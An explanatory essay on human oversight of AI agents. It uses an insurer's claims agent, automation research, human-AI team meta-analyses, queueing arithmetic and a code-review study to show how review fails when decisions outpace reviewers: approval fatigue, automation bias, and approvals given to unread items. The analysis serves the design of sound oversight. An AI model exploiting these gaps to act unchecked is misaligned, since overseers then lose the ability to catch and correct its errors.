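# Sharing responsibility between people and AI when decisions come faster than they can be reviewed

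## What changes when an AI decides faster than a person can check

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor its decisions and can correct the system, stop it or refuse its output. This assumes that a person can review a decision about as fast as the system makes it.

An insurer puts an AI agent (a system that uses tools to carry out tasks with many steps) in charge of its smaller claims. The agent reads the policy, the photographs and the repair estimate, decides the claim, and instructs the bank. It settles 1,000 claims an hour. Every settlement letter carries the claims manager's name, because the insurer's rules require a named person behind each decision. If she needs six minutes to read a file carefully, she can read ten an hour, and the other 990 go out under her name unread.

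She has a login, a stop button and the authority to overrule the agent, but whether she can oversee it in practice depends on the claim.

### Three causes of failed review

Review can fail because the deadline is shorter than human reaction time, because there are more decisions than the reviewers can check, or because the content is too hard to judge in the time given. The insurer has all three problems, and each needs a different remedy.

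A short deadline can rule out human review even when there is only one decision to make all day. When a policyholder is at a car-hire desk after an accident, the insurer's AI agent has half a second to authorise the charge before the card terminal times out, so the manager cannot take part in the decision. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) concluded that industrial plants need a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within a few seconds, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the process. The insurer therefore has to set up safeguards in advance: a ceiling on what the agent may authorise, an automatic block on odd patterns, and a way to recover the money the next day.

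Reaction time here includes the time a person needs to understand what is happening. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who steps in without that preparation may need many minutes to know whether to stop the system, even if she can reach the stop button in a second.

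The volume of claims is a separate problem. Most of the thousand are for cracked windscreens at ordinary prices, and the manager could judge any one of them, but she can't judge them all. More reviewers would help (a hundred, at six minutes a file), as would a slower agent or a good rule for choosing which files she reads. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the same overload among people at work whose AI agents produce intermediate steps and outputs faster than anyone can meaningfully review them.

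Another claim is for a house that has begun to sink. The file contains three engineers' reports that contradict one another, and the manager has ten minutes to review it. She might do better with a structural engineer's help, a week to study the file, or an agent that sets out its reasoning in steps she can test one by one. Ten colleagues who know no more about foundations than she does would not help.

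Bainbridge pointed out that a firm often installs a computer because it decides faster than a person, on more dimensions and by more exact criteria. No person can then check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if the firm bought the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear how far that opinion can be trusted. Bainbridge called monitoring of this kind "an impossible task". She argued that if people are to monitor the decisions in detail, the computer must decide by methods and at a rate they can follow, even where a less transparent method would be technically more efficient. Mitchell and colleagues add that the text and code current AI systems generate often have no single correct answer to check against, a complication that did not arise in the industrial plants Bainbridge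 wrote about.

Giving a reviewer one decision and unlimited time shows why she cannot check the AI's decisions. If she still cannot judge it, the content is too hard for her. If she can judge it, but only after it has taken effect, the deadline is too short. If she can judge each decision in time but not all of the day's decisions, there are too many of them.

The causes also affect one another. A manager who faces a long queue will cut her review time from six minutes per file to one, and some files she could easily have judged in six minutes may then be too hard. An insurer that hires ninety-nine more reviewers solves the problem with the windscreen claims but not the one at the car-hire desk, and it helps with the sinking house only if one of the new reviewers understands foundations.

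### The terms, in the insurer's case

With a *human in the loop*, a decision takes effect only after a person approves it. For example, the insurer pays each claim only after the manager clicks "approve". With a *human on the loop*, decisions take effect without approval while a person watches and can step in. In this case, the agent pays claims without waiting, and the manager follows a dashboard with a stop button.

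People use "human in the loop" more loosely than this. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to three sources. In aviation, the person is there to prevent unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential acts; and in machine learning, to supply corrections that developers use to train the next model. A vendor who promises a human in the loop could mean any of these roles, so it helps for a buyer to ask whether the system can send a payment while that person is away.

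Requiring the manager's approval does not by itself ensure that she reads the claims. If the agent can decide 1,000 claims an hour and she can review only ten, she must either slow the agent to ten an hour or approve claims without reading them. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

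Two further terms describe how a reviewer can fail. *Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less closely than is needed to notice its failures, an effect that psychologists have also studied in experiments. For example, after a quiet month, the manager glances at the dashboard between e-mails and misses that the agent has begun to pay for hail damage twice. *Automation bias* is relying on automated advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, the agent raises no fraud warning on a claim, and the manager approves it without opening the photographs, which show a different car. A manager who watched the agent more closely could still make this second mistake, because it concerns what she accepts as evidence on a claim.

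Everyday speech has one word, "responsible", for three things that can fall on different people.

*Moral responsibility* means deserving praise or blame for an outcome, which usually requires control and knowledge. If the manager knew that the agent was refusing valid claims from one district and left it running, her colleagues would be right to blame her.

*Accountability* is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Even if the manager did not know about those refusals, she must account for them to the insurer's board, which can dismiss her.

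*Liability* is the legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. The insurer owes the refused policyholders their money even if nobody on its staff did anything blameworthy.

The signature on the letters establishes at most who has to answer questions. The manager does not learn what was in the 990 files she skipped by signing, and the case for blaming her is weak without that knowledge. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a harm seems to deserve blame but nobody meets the conditions for being blamed.

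### From control rooms to AI agents

The division of labour at the insurer is much older than AI agents. Engineers call it supervisory control. A computer runs the machine from moment to moment, while a person sets its goals, watches the readings and occasionally steps in. Pipelines and waterworks run this way. In one form, the process runs on its own and the supervisor intervenes when she thinks she should. In another, the machine receives an instruction, carries it out, reports back and waits for the next. Supervisory control let engineers automate a job piece by piece and leave the parts they couldn't yet automate to the supervisor.

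Bainbridge's paper is about those leftover tasks. She wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She began with the designer, who may regard the operator as unreliable and try to design him out of the system. The designer automates whatever he can specify and leaves the operator the tasks he could not think how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support for doing them. The operator is left to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, to take over or call someone who can.

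The operator will monitor the system badly. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can replace the constant watching, but then somebody must notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring the operator to keep a written log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

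Taking over is worse, because it requires skills that operators stop practicing once a process is automated. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, because people best recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Yet operators take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so they need to be more skilled than average. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She also relayed a concern that former manual operators were monitoring the first automated plants using skills that later generations could not be expected to have.

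The same pattern appears at the insurer. Its staff used to learn the job by handling simple claims, such as those for broken windscreens. The AI agent now handles those claims, which leaves staff with harder ones, such as those for subsidence.

*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument based on other people's studies and on observation of industrial plants, so it does not show how much skill people who supervise AI agents would lose. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same irony applies to these supervisors, but they call the evidence emerging. In one finding they cite, experienced software developers trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do and assumed that code was correct once it passed its tests.

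Bainbridge's operators, however, were waiting for rare faults. A claims agent that errs once in twenty files gives an attentive reviewer constant practice at finding errors, and her main problem is the number of files. Bainbridge's irony applies more strongly as the agent improves, because errors become rare while the letters still go out under the reviewer's name.

### Why the matter became pressing in 2025 and 2026

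Bainbridge was writing about control rooms and cockpits. By 2026 the same arrangement had reached desk work. Some of the clearest numbers come from programming, because AI companies publish how much of their own code AI writes.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the share of code merged into the company's codebase that came from Claude, its AI system, rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to above 80% in May 2026. Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing put Claude's share of code contributions at more than 90% in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated 25% of the company's new code in 2024, 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code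 is AI-generated* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that Google's engineers still approve the code.

These figures come from the companies that sell the tools. Anthropic conceded in the filing that outsiders have not verified several of its operating metrics. It also did not define a "contribution", as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out, or state how much of the generated code reaches production without human retouching. The 80% figure counted lines merged to production, while Anthropic explained in the same publication that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code. Some of the apparent rise between May and September may therefore come from a change in what the company counted. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*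 had already doubted that an earlier claim of 90%, from the autumn of 2025, was true at the time.

The share of code written by AI was lower outside the AI developers. According to Fortune (2026), Microsoft's chief executive gave a figure of about 30% in April 2025, and a study in *Science* put the share at about 29% for Python functions from the United States on the code-hosting site GitHub. Nobody has measured the share for the whole software industry.

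The amount of code each person has to read matters more for review, though, than the share that AI writes. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The number is a better measure of reading load, because a reviewer has to read the superfluous lines too. For the third quarter, the filing reported more than 45 times the 2024 average per engineer, though this may have been counted differently. If a colleague's daily output took an hour to read in 2024, eight times as much would fill a working day, and 45 times as much would fill more than a working week. Anthropic wrote that human code review had become "a new bottleneck", and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before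 they merge.

Agents also spend time waiting for people. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* summarises Anthropic's study of its own workforce, which found that its agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human instructions, decisions, feedback or approvals. That much idle time gives a company a reason to ask for fewer approvals. The same article reports that Anthropic's junior technical hiring fell from 27% to 9%. If junior engineers learn to judge code by writing it, the worry about later generations of operators applies to programmers too, though the effect will take years to show.

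Anthropic has described this risk for the company as a whole, because the data it uses to track its models' progress arrive late and it might notice a sharp acceleration only afterward, according to Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). The company added that it does not expect to be able to safely use Claude to build successive generations of its most advanced models without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

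## Choosing how to divide the work between the person and the AI

An organisation that wants a person involved in an AI's decisions has to choose when that person comes in. The insurer could have its claims manager decide every claim with the agent's advice, or it could let the agent decide them all and have her read a sample a month later. People call both human oversight, but the two arrangements give her different amounts of time and make her responsible for different things.

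### Five arrangements

In the most cautious arrangement, the agent only advises. The manager reads the file, considers the agent's opinion along with everything else, and decides for herself. Under an approval rule, the agent drafts the decision and the letter, and she accepts the draft or changes it. In both arrangements, no claim is paid until she acts on it.

Under a veto rule, an insurer's AI agent announces that it will pay a claim at four o'clock and does so unless the human reviewer objects. The insurer could instead let the agent settle ordinary claims at once and pass exceptions to the reviewer, such as claims above £5,000 or files with conflicting reports. Or the agent could settle every claim, and the reviewer could audit a sample afterwards.

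| Arrangement | Who makes the last move | How much time the person has | What the person can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI advises | The person | As long as the case can wait | The decision, including the weight she gave to the advice |
| The AI proposes and a person approves | The person | The working day divided by the length of the queue | Approving an error that a careful reading would have caught, if the queue left time for one |
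| The AI acts unless vetoed | The AI, unless the person objects in time | The veto period, minus the time she needs to notice and understand the case | Letting through a decision that she saw and had time to stop |
| The AI acts and hands over exceptions | The AI on routine cases, the person on exceptions | None on routine cases; on exceptions, as long as the case can wait | Her decisions on the exceptions, and the hand-over rule if she wrote it |
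| The AI acts and people audit later | The AI | None beforehand; afterwards, whatever the audit budget allows | The quality of the audit, and what she did about the errors she found |

The last column concerns blame. The manager's accountability to her employer can extend further.

An approval rule can turn into a veto rule without anyone choosing it. Once the reviewer approves any claim that doesn't look odd, the agent's draft stands unless she objects, though the records will still show a human decision on every claim.

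The choice depends a good deal on whether the insurer can undo a mistake. A later audit is enough if the agent overpaid a windscreen claim by £20, but it comes too late for a family whose claim for emergency accommodation the agent refused on a Friday night.

### Automating some parts of a decision and not others

The insurer can also divide the work within a single decision, which the table treats as one unit. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can set the level of automation for each function separately, from fully manual to fully automatic.

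Engineers previously used a scale by Sheridan and Verplank that gave each system as a whole one of ten levels of automation. A single level cannot describe a system that gathers all the information but leaves every decision to a person. The scale also suggests that more automation always means less human control, which is not necessarily true. An agent that lays three engineers' reports side by side and marks where they disagree gives the manager more control over the claim for the sinking house than an unsorted file would.

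For that claim, the insurer might automate almost all of the gathering and a little of the analysis, and leave the decision to the manager and a structural engineer. The agent could then instruct the bank, because sending a payment that someone has already approved takes no judgement. At the car-hire desk, the insurer has to automate all four functions or not offer the service.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each setting first by how it affects the person's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skills. Designers would then consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. The person came first because automation changes the work that remains for her. If the agent gives the manager a fraud score instead of the photographs, she will get through more files but have little to help her notice when a score is wrong.

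Some human factors researchers have criticized the framework. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a position paper by David Kaber, called its predictive value questionable and disputed that levels of automation are useful for designing or running highly automated systems. If they are right, an insurer can still use the four functions as a checklist to identify what it has automated, but it can't use the framework to choose the best setting. It will have to measure how the person and the agent perform together.

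### When a reviewer improves accuracy

Suppose the insurer uses an approval rule and the manager reads every claim. Three numbers determine whether her review makes the decisions more accurate:

- *a* is the probability that the agent's decision is right;
- *c* is the share of the agent's errors that she corrects;
- *f* is the share of the agent's correct decisions that she wrongly overrides.

The final decision is right if the agent was right and she left it alone, or if the agent was wrong and she corrected it. Together they have an accuracy of

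a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c.

Without her, the accuracy is a. Subtracting one from the other gives the effect of the review, (1 − a)c − af, so review helps only if

(1 − a)c > af.

Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time, and a manager corrects 60% of its errors but wrongly overrides 10% of its correct decisions. Out of 1,000 claims, the agent gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The manager fixes 60 of the errors but spoils 90 of the correct decisions, leaving 870 correct. Together they are right 87% of the time, compared with 90% for the agent alone.

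She can't easily notice this, because she did find 60 real errors and the other 90 decisions she overrode also looked like errors to her. To break even while catching 60% of the errors, she could wrongly override at most 60 of the 900 correct decisions, or about 6.7%.

The condition is equivalent to c/f > a/(1 − a). With an agent that is right 90% of the time, the manager must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong decision as to overturn a right one. At 99%, she must be more than 99 times as likely, so if she still corrects 60% of the errors, she must override no more than about 0.6% of the correct decisions. At 70%, with the same correction rate, she could override a quarter of the correct decisions and still do some good. If an insurer improves its agent and keeps the same reviewer, her overrides may therefore start to do more harm than good.

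Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". In the formula, misuse lowers *c* and disuse raises *f*. Reducing one can increase the other. Suppose the insurer warns the manager that she trusts the agent too much, and she becomes more suspicious of all its decisions. If she now corrects 80% of the errors but overrides 15% of the correct decisions, accuracy falls from 0.87 to 0.845.

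The formula weights every mistake equally, but an insurer may not want to. In the example, the reviewer spoils three correct decisions for every two errors she fixes. If an uncorrected error by the agent costs more than one and a half times as much as a wrongful override, her review saves money before counting her salary, even though it lowers accuracy.

A repair estimate can also be wrong in more than one way, so she may replace one wrong figure with another, which does not count towards *c*. To estimate *f*, the insurer has to find out which of her overrides were mistakes, not just count them.

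Everything so far assumes that she reads every file. If she can read only ten in a thousand, picked at random, her effect on overall accuracy, whether good or bad, is only a hundredth as large.

The agent could pick the files instead. Suppose it hands over only claims on which it is right 60% of the time. If she still corrected 60% of its errors and wrongly overrode 10% of its correct decisions, she would raise accuracy on those claims from 0.60 to 0.78. This gain is the main attraction of handing over exceptions. The estimate is optimistic, since claims hard for the agent will often be hard for her too.

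### What experiments have found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks with different scoring, they used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

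People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On average, giving the whole task to the stronger partner would have produced better results on the performance measures used. This comparison is demanding because an employer may not know in advance which partner is stronger.

The average combines two opposite effects. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the AI alone was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

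Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design and the same pool of online workers for different tasks. In one task, participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. Alone, they were right 55% of the time and the AI was right 73%, while the two together reached 69%. In another, participants classified pictures of birds. The AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81%, and together they reached 90%.

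Because the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, the formula gives the same threshold for both. A participant had to be about 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The 17-point gain on the birds means participants corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. On the hotel reviews, they must have spoiled at least 5% of its correct answers, and more if they corrected any errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. If this hypothesis is right, non-specialists assigned to check a more accurate system may be poor at judging when to trust it.

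The kind of task also mattered. When participants chose between fixed options, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better (g = 0.19). Only 34 results concerned creative tasks, and that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but it was statistically different from the loss in decision tasks. The researchers attribute the difference to the routine filling-in that creative work includes, which an AI can take over. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the complete decision, and the person then picked the final answer.

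These experiments predate current AI systems, and few used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis that updates itself, using AI agents to find and read papers and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the October 2026 run, which covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever was better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

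The second figure is based on only 171 results from 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. Excluding the outlying experiments reduces it to a loss of 0.20. The automated method adds some doubt, since the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the newest systems.

I don't think the change from 0.23 to 0.35 shows that collaboration is getting worse, since the tasks differ and the intervals overlap.

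The two analyses support the conclusion that adding a person to a capable AI, or an AI to a capable person, often gives worse results than letting the better one work alone.

Dividing the task looks more promising. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned the person and the AI separate subtasks in advance, too few for a firm result. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different subtasks, whether the baseline was people alone or the better of the two alone. They call this analysis exploratory because experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways. The finding fits the idea of automating the functions of a decision separately. The update also found that people gained more from AI that explained its output, whereas the earlier analysis found no significant effect of explanations.

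In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as under the advice and approval rules. The analysis therefore provides much less evidence about vetoes and later audits.

A recent classification shows the same gap. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 54 experimental studies by how the members depend on one another, whether they could swap roles, who leads and how they communicate. Five types accounted for most of the studies:

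- *AI assistant* (18 studies): one AI makes a recommendation, and one person makes the final decision.
- *Ad hoc dependency* (11 studies): three or more members with different roles share the leadership, such as a human pilot, a human photographer and an AI navigator on a reconnaissance flight.
- *Ad hoc forced dependency* (6 studies): a person leads an AI, and neither can finish the job alone, as in a cooking game where each controls part of the kitchen.
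- *Paired equanimity* (4 studies): one person and one AI do the same job side by side, such as scoring goals in a video game.
- *Group equanimity* (3 studies): three or more members do the same job, such as answering quiz questions together.

Hughes and Habli warn that findings from one type may not apply to another. They found no experiments with a leader outside the team, and none in which members contributed without interacting. A manager who audits settled claims a month later resembles both missing cases. Their search covered only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so they may have missed relevant work under other names. Still, an insurer that lets its agent act first should be wary of relying on experiments in which a person always made the final decision.

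### How experts delegate

Reviewing an answer is a different skill from deciding whether to let the AI answer at all. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied both in two quiz tournaments, where 23 experienced players formed nine teams and drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16.

In one phase, the first player to press a buzzer answered for the whole team. If the answer was wrong, the team could lose points and the chance to try the question again. An AI teammate could buzz in on its own unless the humans had muted it beforehand. The humans therefore had to judge the AI without seeing its answer, much as an insurer does when it lets an agent settle a class of claims.

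The players used muting fairly well. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active throughout, and that the teams captured 79% of the gain available with perfect foresight. But the players' timing was poor. Only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, while 73% came too late, when the AI might already have lost the team points. The other 18% came too early, by an average of almost ten questions in a twenty-question game. One strong team muted so readily that it lost points its AI would have won.

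In the other phase, the humans first agreed on an answer. They then saw the answers of two AIs, with confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer. The humans' initial answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% for picking the best AI teammate for each question with hindsight.

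This is the opposite of the average result in the meta-analyses, and the set-up helps explain why. The question writers deliberately mixed things people find hard with things AI finds hard, so each could make up for the other's weaknesses. A quiz player can also often recognise a right answer that she couldn't have produced, whereas the claims manager can't tell just from reading it whether a leaking drain is the reason a house is sinking. The AIs ran on older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a stronger AI would leave the players fewer errors to correct.

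When one of the two AIs agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt an available right answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% overall. The AI's agreement reassured the players even though it was wrong. This matters to any organisation that has one AI check another and shows the reviewer both verdicts. Decisions that relied on confidence scores were right only 52.3% of the time.

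The teams improved with practice. When the two AIs disagreed, the teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% by the end. The quiz gave them quick feedback, but a manager who wrongly refuses a claim may never learn of the mistake.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants worked on grammar, travel and questions about images. Here too, those who believed more strongly that the AI would be correct were more likely to hand decisions to it. Their general knowledge of AI had no reliable effect. For the insurer, this suggests that a record of how often this agent has been right on each type of claim may affect the manager's delegation more than a course on how AI works.

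### Reasons for a human decision-maker besides accuracy

Someone could accept all of these figures and still want a person to decide, because, as Vaccaro and colleagues note, legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation. In those settings, the useful comparison is between a person with AI and a person without it, and the person with AI does better on average. They add that a person may be worth including if she prevents rare but very serious errors, even where the AI is more accurate overall.

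Other reasons for having the manager decide a claim apply even if the manager is no more accurate than the agent. A policyholder may accept a refusal more readily from someone with the authority to make it, under rules he can question. He may want to appeal to a person who can hear what the file left out and change the result. He may also want someone to explain the decision and answer to the insurer's board if the explanation is bad.

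But she can only offer it if she has the time and the authority. In the worked example, her involvement also led to 30 more wrong decisions per 1,000 claims, and the people who received them can fairly complain if the insurer's only defence is that a human was involved.

The insurer could reduce this conflict by letting the agent decide ordinary claims and having the manager hear appeals. People tend to appeal when they think the decision was wrong, so the agent is probably less accurate than usual on appealed claims, and the manager's review is more likely to help. But appeals catch only some errors. Nobody appeals an overpayment, and some people with good claims give up after the first refusal, so the insurer would still need to audit undisputed claims.

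Some claims also have no correct answer. When the evidence is evenly balanced, somebody has to decide how much benefit of the doubt the insurer should give the policyholder. The formula cannot settle that, because it assumes that each decision is either right or wrong. The agent can apply a policy on doubtful claims a thousand times an hour, but there is a case for having people choose the policy and defend it to those it disappoints, even if they are no more accurate than the agent.

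## Working out how many decisions people can review

Wherever an insurer puts a person in its claims process, it needs to know how many claims that person can read. It can work out a rough answer by hand in five minutes, and it should do so before promising anyone that people check the agent's decisions.

### Capacity at three minutes a claim

Suppose the insurer limits the agent to simple claims, such as broken windscreens, and gives the claims manager four colleagues to help review them. The agent decides 1,000 claims an hour and gets 1% of them wrong, or ten an hour. A careful review of a simple claim takes three minutes, so one reviewer can check 20 claims an hour and all five can check 100. Their *review capacity*, the number of decisions the available reviewers can check carefully in a given time, is 100 claims an hour.

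If the reviewers choose 100 claims at random, they read a tenth of the total and see one of the ten errors on average. If they catch 80% of the errors they see, they stop 0.8 errors an hour, and the other 9.2 reach policyholders. An agent that erred on 0.92% of claims would do as well with no review, even if the reviewers never overturned a correct decision.

With R reviewers, t minutes per review, an error rate e and a catch rate c, the number of errors caught per hour is

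(60R / t) × e × c.

The agent's speed does not appear in the formula. Once the agent decides more claims than the reviewers can read, making it faster increases the number of errors they miss but not the number they catch. At 2,000 claims an hour, the five reviewers would still catch 0.8 errors, now out of 20.

Reading every claim carefully would require either 50 reviewers or an agent limited to 100 claims an hour. The five reviewers would catch more errors, though, if they had a good guide to where to look.

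The five reviewers could instead check every claim. They have 18,000 seconds between them in an hour, which leaves 18 seconds per claim. Quick checks might stop more errors than careful reading of a random tenth, which stops 8% of them, because some errors, such as an extra zero in a payment, take only a second to see. But hurried reviewers might also overturn some of the 990 correct decisions. If they wrongly overturned 1% of those, they would introduce about ten errors an hour, as many as the agent makes.

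Quick looks also leave a human approval on all 1,000 claims, whereas a sample shows plainly that nobody read the other 900.

The three-minute review time and the 80% catch rate are the least certain numbers in the example. Reviewers take breaks, look for missing documents and answer the phone. If they read for only 45 minutes in each hour, their capacity falls from 100 to 75. The catch rate also drops as their attention fades over a session. The insurer can estimate both numbers on a day without a backlog by giving reviewers claims whose right answers it already knows, timing them and counting the errors they catch.

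### Why queues grow before reviewers reach capacity

If an insurer's reviewers can check 100 claims an hour, sending them 100 an hour would create a backlog. Waits would become long well before the rate reached 100.

A reviewer might check 20 claims an hour on average. Claims arrive at random moments, and some take her longer than others. When none are waiting, she sits idle and can't save that time for later. When four arrive together, three have to wait. If ten claims arrive an hour, she can clear a backlog of ten in about an hour. If 18 arrive an hour, she reduces the backlog by only two claims an hour, so clearing the same ten takes about five hours, and more bunches will arrive in the meantime.

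The simplest model of this is the single-server queue, in which arrivals are random, review times follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few long ones), and the reviewer takes claims in order. With λ arrivals an hour and a reviewer who can complete μ an hour, the mean wait before she opens a claim is

λ / (μ(μ − λ)) hours.

For μ = 20 and λ = 10, the wait is 10 / (20 × 10) = 0.05 hours, or 3 minutes. For λ = 18, it is 18 / (20 × 2) = 0.45 hours, or 27 minutes. An 80% increase in her workload makes the wait nine times as long.

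| Arrivals per hour | Mean wait | Average number of claims waiting | Share of claims that wait over half an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 minutes | 0.5 | 0.3% |
| 15 | 9 minutes | 2.3 | 6% |
| 18 | 27 minutes | 8.1 | 33% |
| 19 | 57 minutes | 18 | 58% |
| 20 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |

The last column matters most under a veto rule. If the insurer sends the reviewer 18 claims an hour and gives her half an hour to object to each, a third will take effect before she opens them, even though the rule nominally gives her time to review every one.

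Sharing a queue shortens waits considerably. If five such reviewers share one queue and 90 claims arrive an hour, each is as busy as the single reviewer with 18, but the mean wait is about 4.6 minutes instead of 27. The wait still rises steeply near capacity, reaching nearly an hour when 99 claims arrive an hour.

Real waits can be shorter or longer than the model predicts. If every review took exactly three minutes, the waits in the table would halve. They would be much longer if the agent released a whole night's claims at nine in the morning. People also hurry through a backlog, which the model leaves out, so a short queue may mean that the insurer has enough reviewers or that they have stopped reading the claims.

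### One company's code reviews as its output tripled

Programming offers the best record of what people do when there is more output than they can review, because code review tools log nearly every step. A programmer or AI agent submits a proposed change, called a pull request. Colleagues can comment on it, ask for revisions or approve it, and someone then merges it into the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. It gave the researchers its data but took no part in the analysis.

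The developers reached the goal in the tenth month. Active developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Across the company, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The load grew even faster in lines of code because the median pull request went from 35 lines to 61.

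The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%. Human review also became less detailed. The share of pull requests on which a person commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half.

If the comparisons all start from early 2025, the number of pull requests with no human review grew about ninefold, because their share rose from 11% to 32% while the total volume tripled. The number with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer in the study commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Their capacity for careful review seems to have stayed about the same, with the extra pull requests either approved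 quickly or not reviewed by a person at all.

The waiting times fit this reading. Among merged pull requests that a person had commented on, the slowest tenth took about 63 hours or more from first commit to merge before the surge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the threshold peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because fewer went through commented review and the company had begun to approve some automatically. A manager watching only the overall figure would have thought the backlog had cleared.

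The share of pull requests that engineers later undid, or *reverted*, declined slightly, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If thinner review had let through many changes that broke the product in obvious ways, engineers would have had to undo them, and the share should have gone up. The researchers also checked whether authors went back to repair their AI-written changes. In the week after such a change was merged, its author was more likely to submit a bug fix, but also more likely, by nearly the same amount, to submit a new feature. This suggests that the author was busy rather than that the change was faulty.

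A flat revert rate doesn't show that the code is as good as before. Somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it, and fewer people were reading the code. Engineers also often repair a fault with a further change instead of undoing the first one. Bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6 with AI use, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests, though the researchers could not tell whether those fixes addressed old faults or new ones. The revert rate also misses security holes that nobody has found and code that will be hard to change in two years. Reverts per developer did rise, by a factor of 1.4, but the rate didn't rise because the total number of pull requests grew faster.

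It is also possible that the human reviews that disappeared had rarely caught the kind of fault that leads to a revert, so the company lost little on this measure by dropping them. Or the AI reviewers may have caught those faults instead. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and they come from one company with generous budgets and many new code repositories, whose developers chose when to start using AI.

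### AI reviewers and the human backlog

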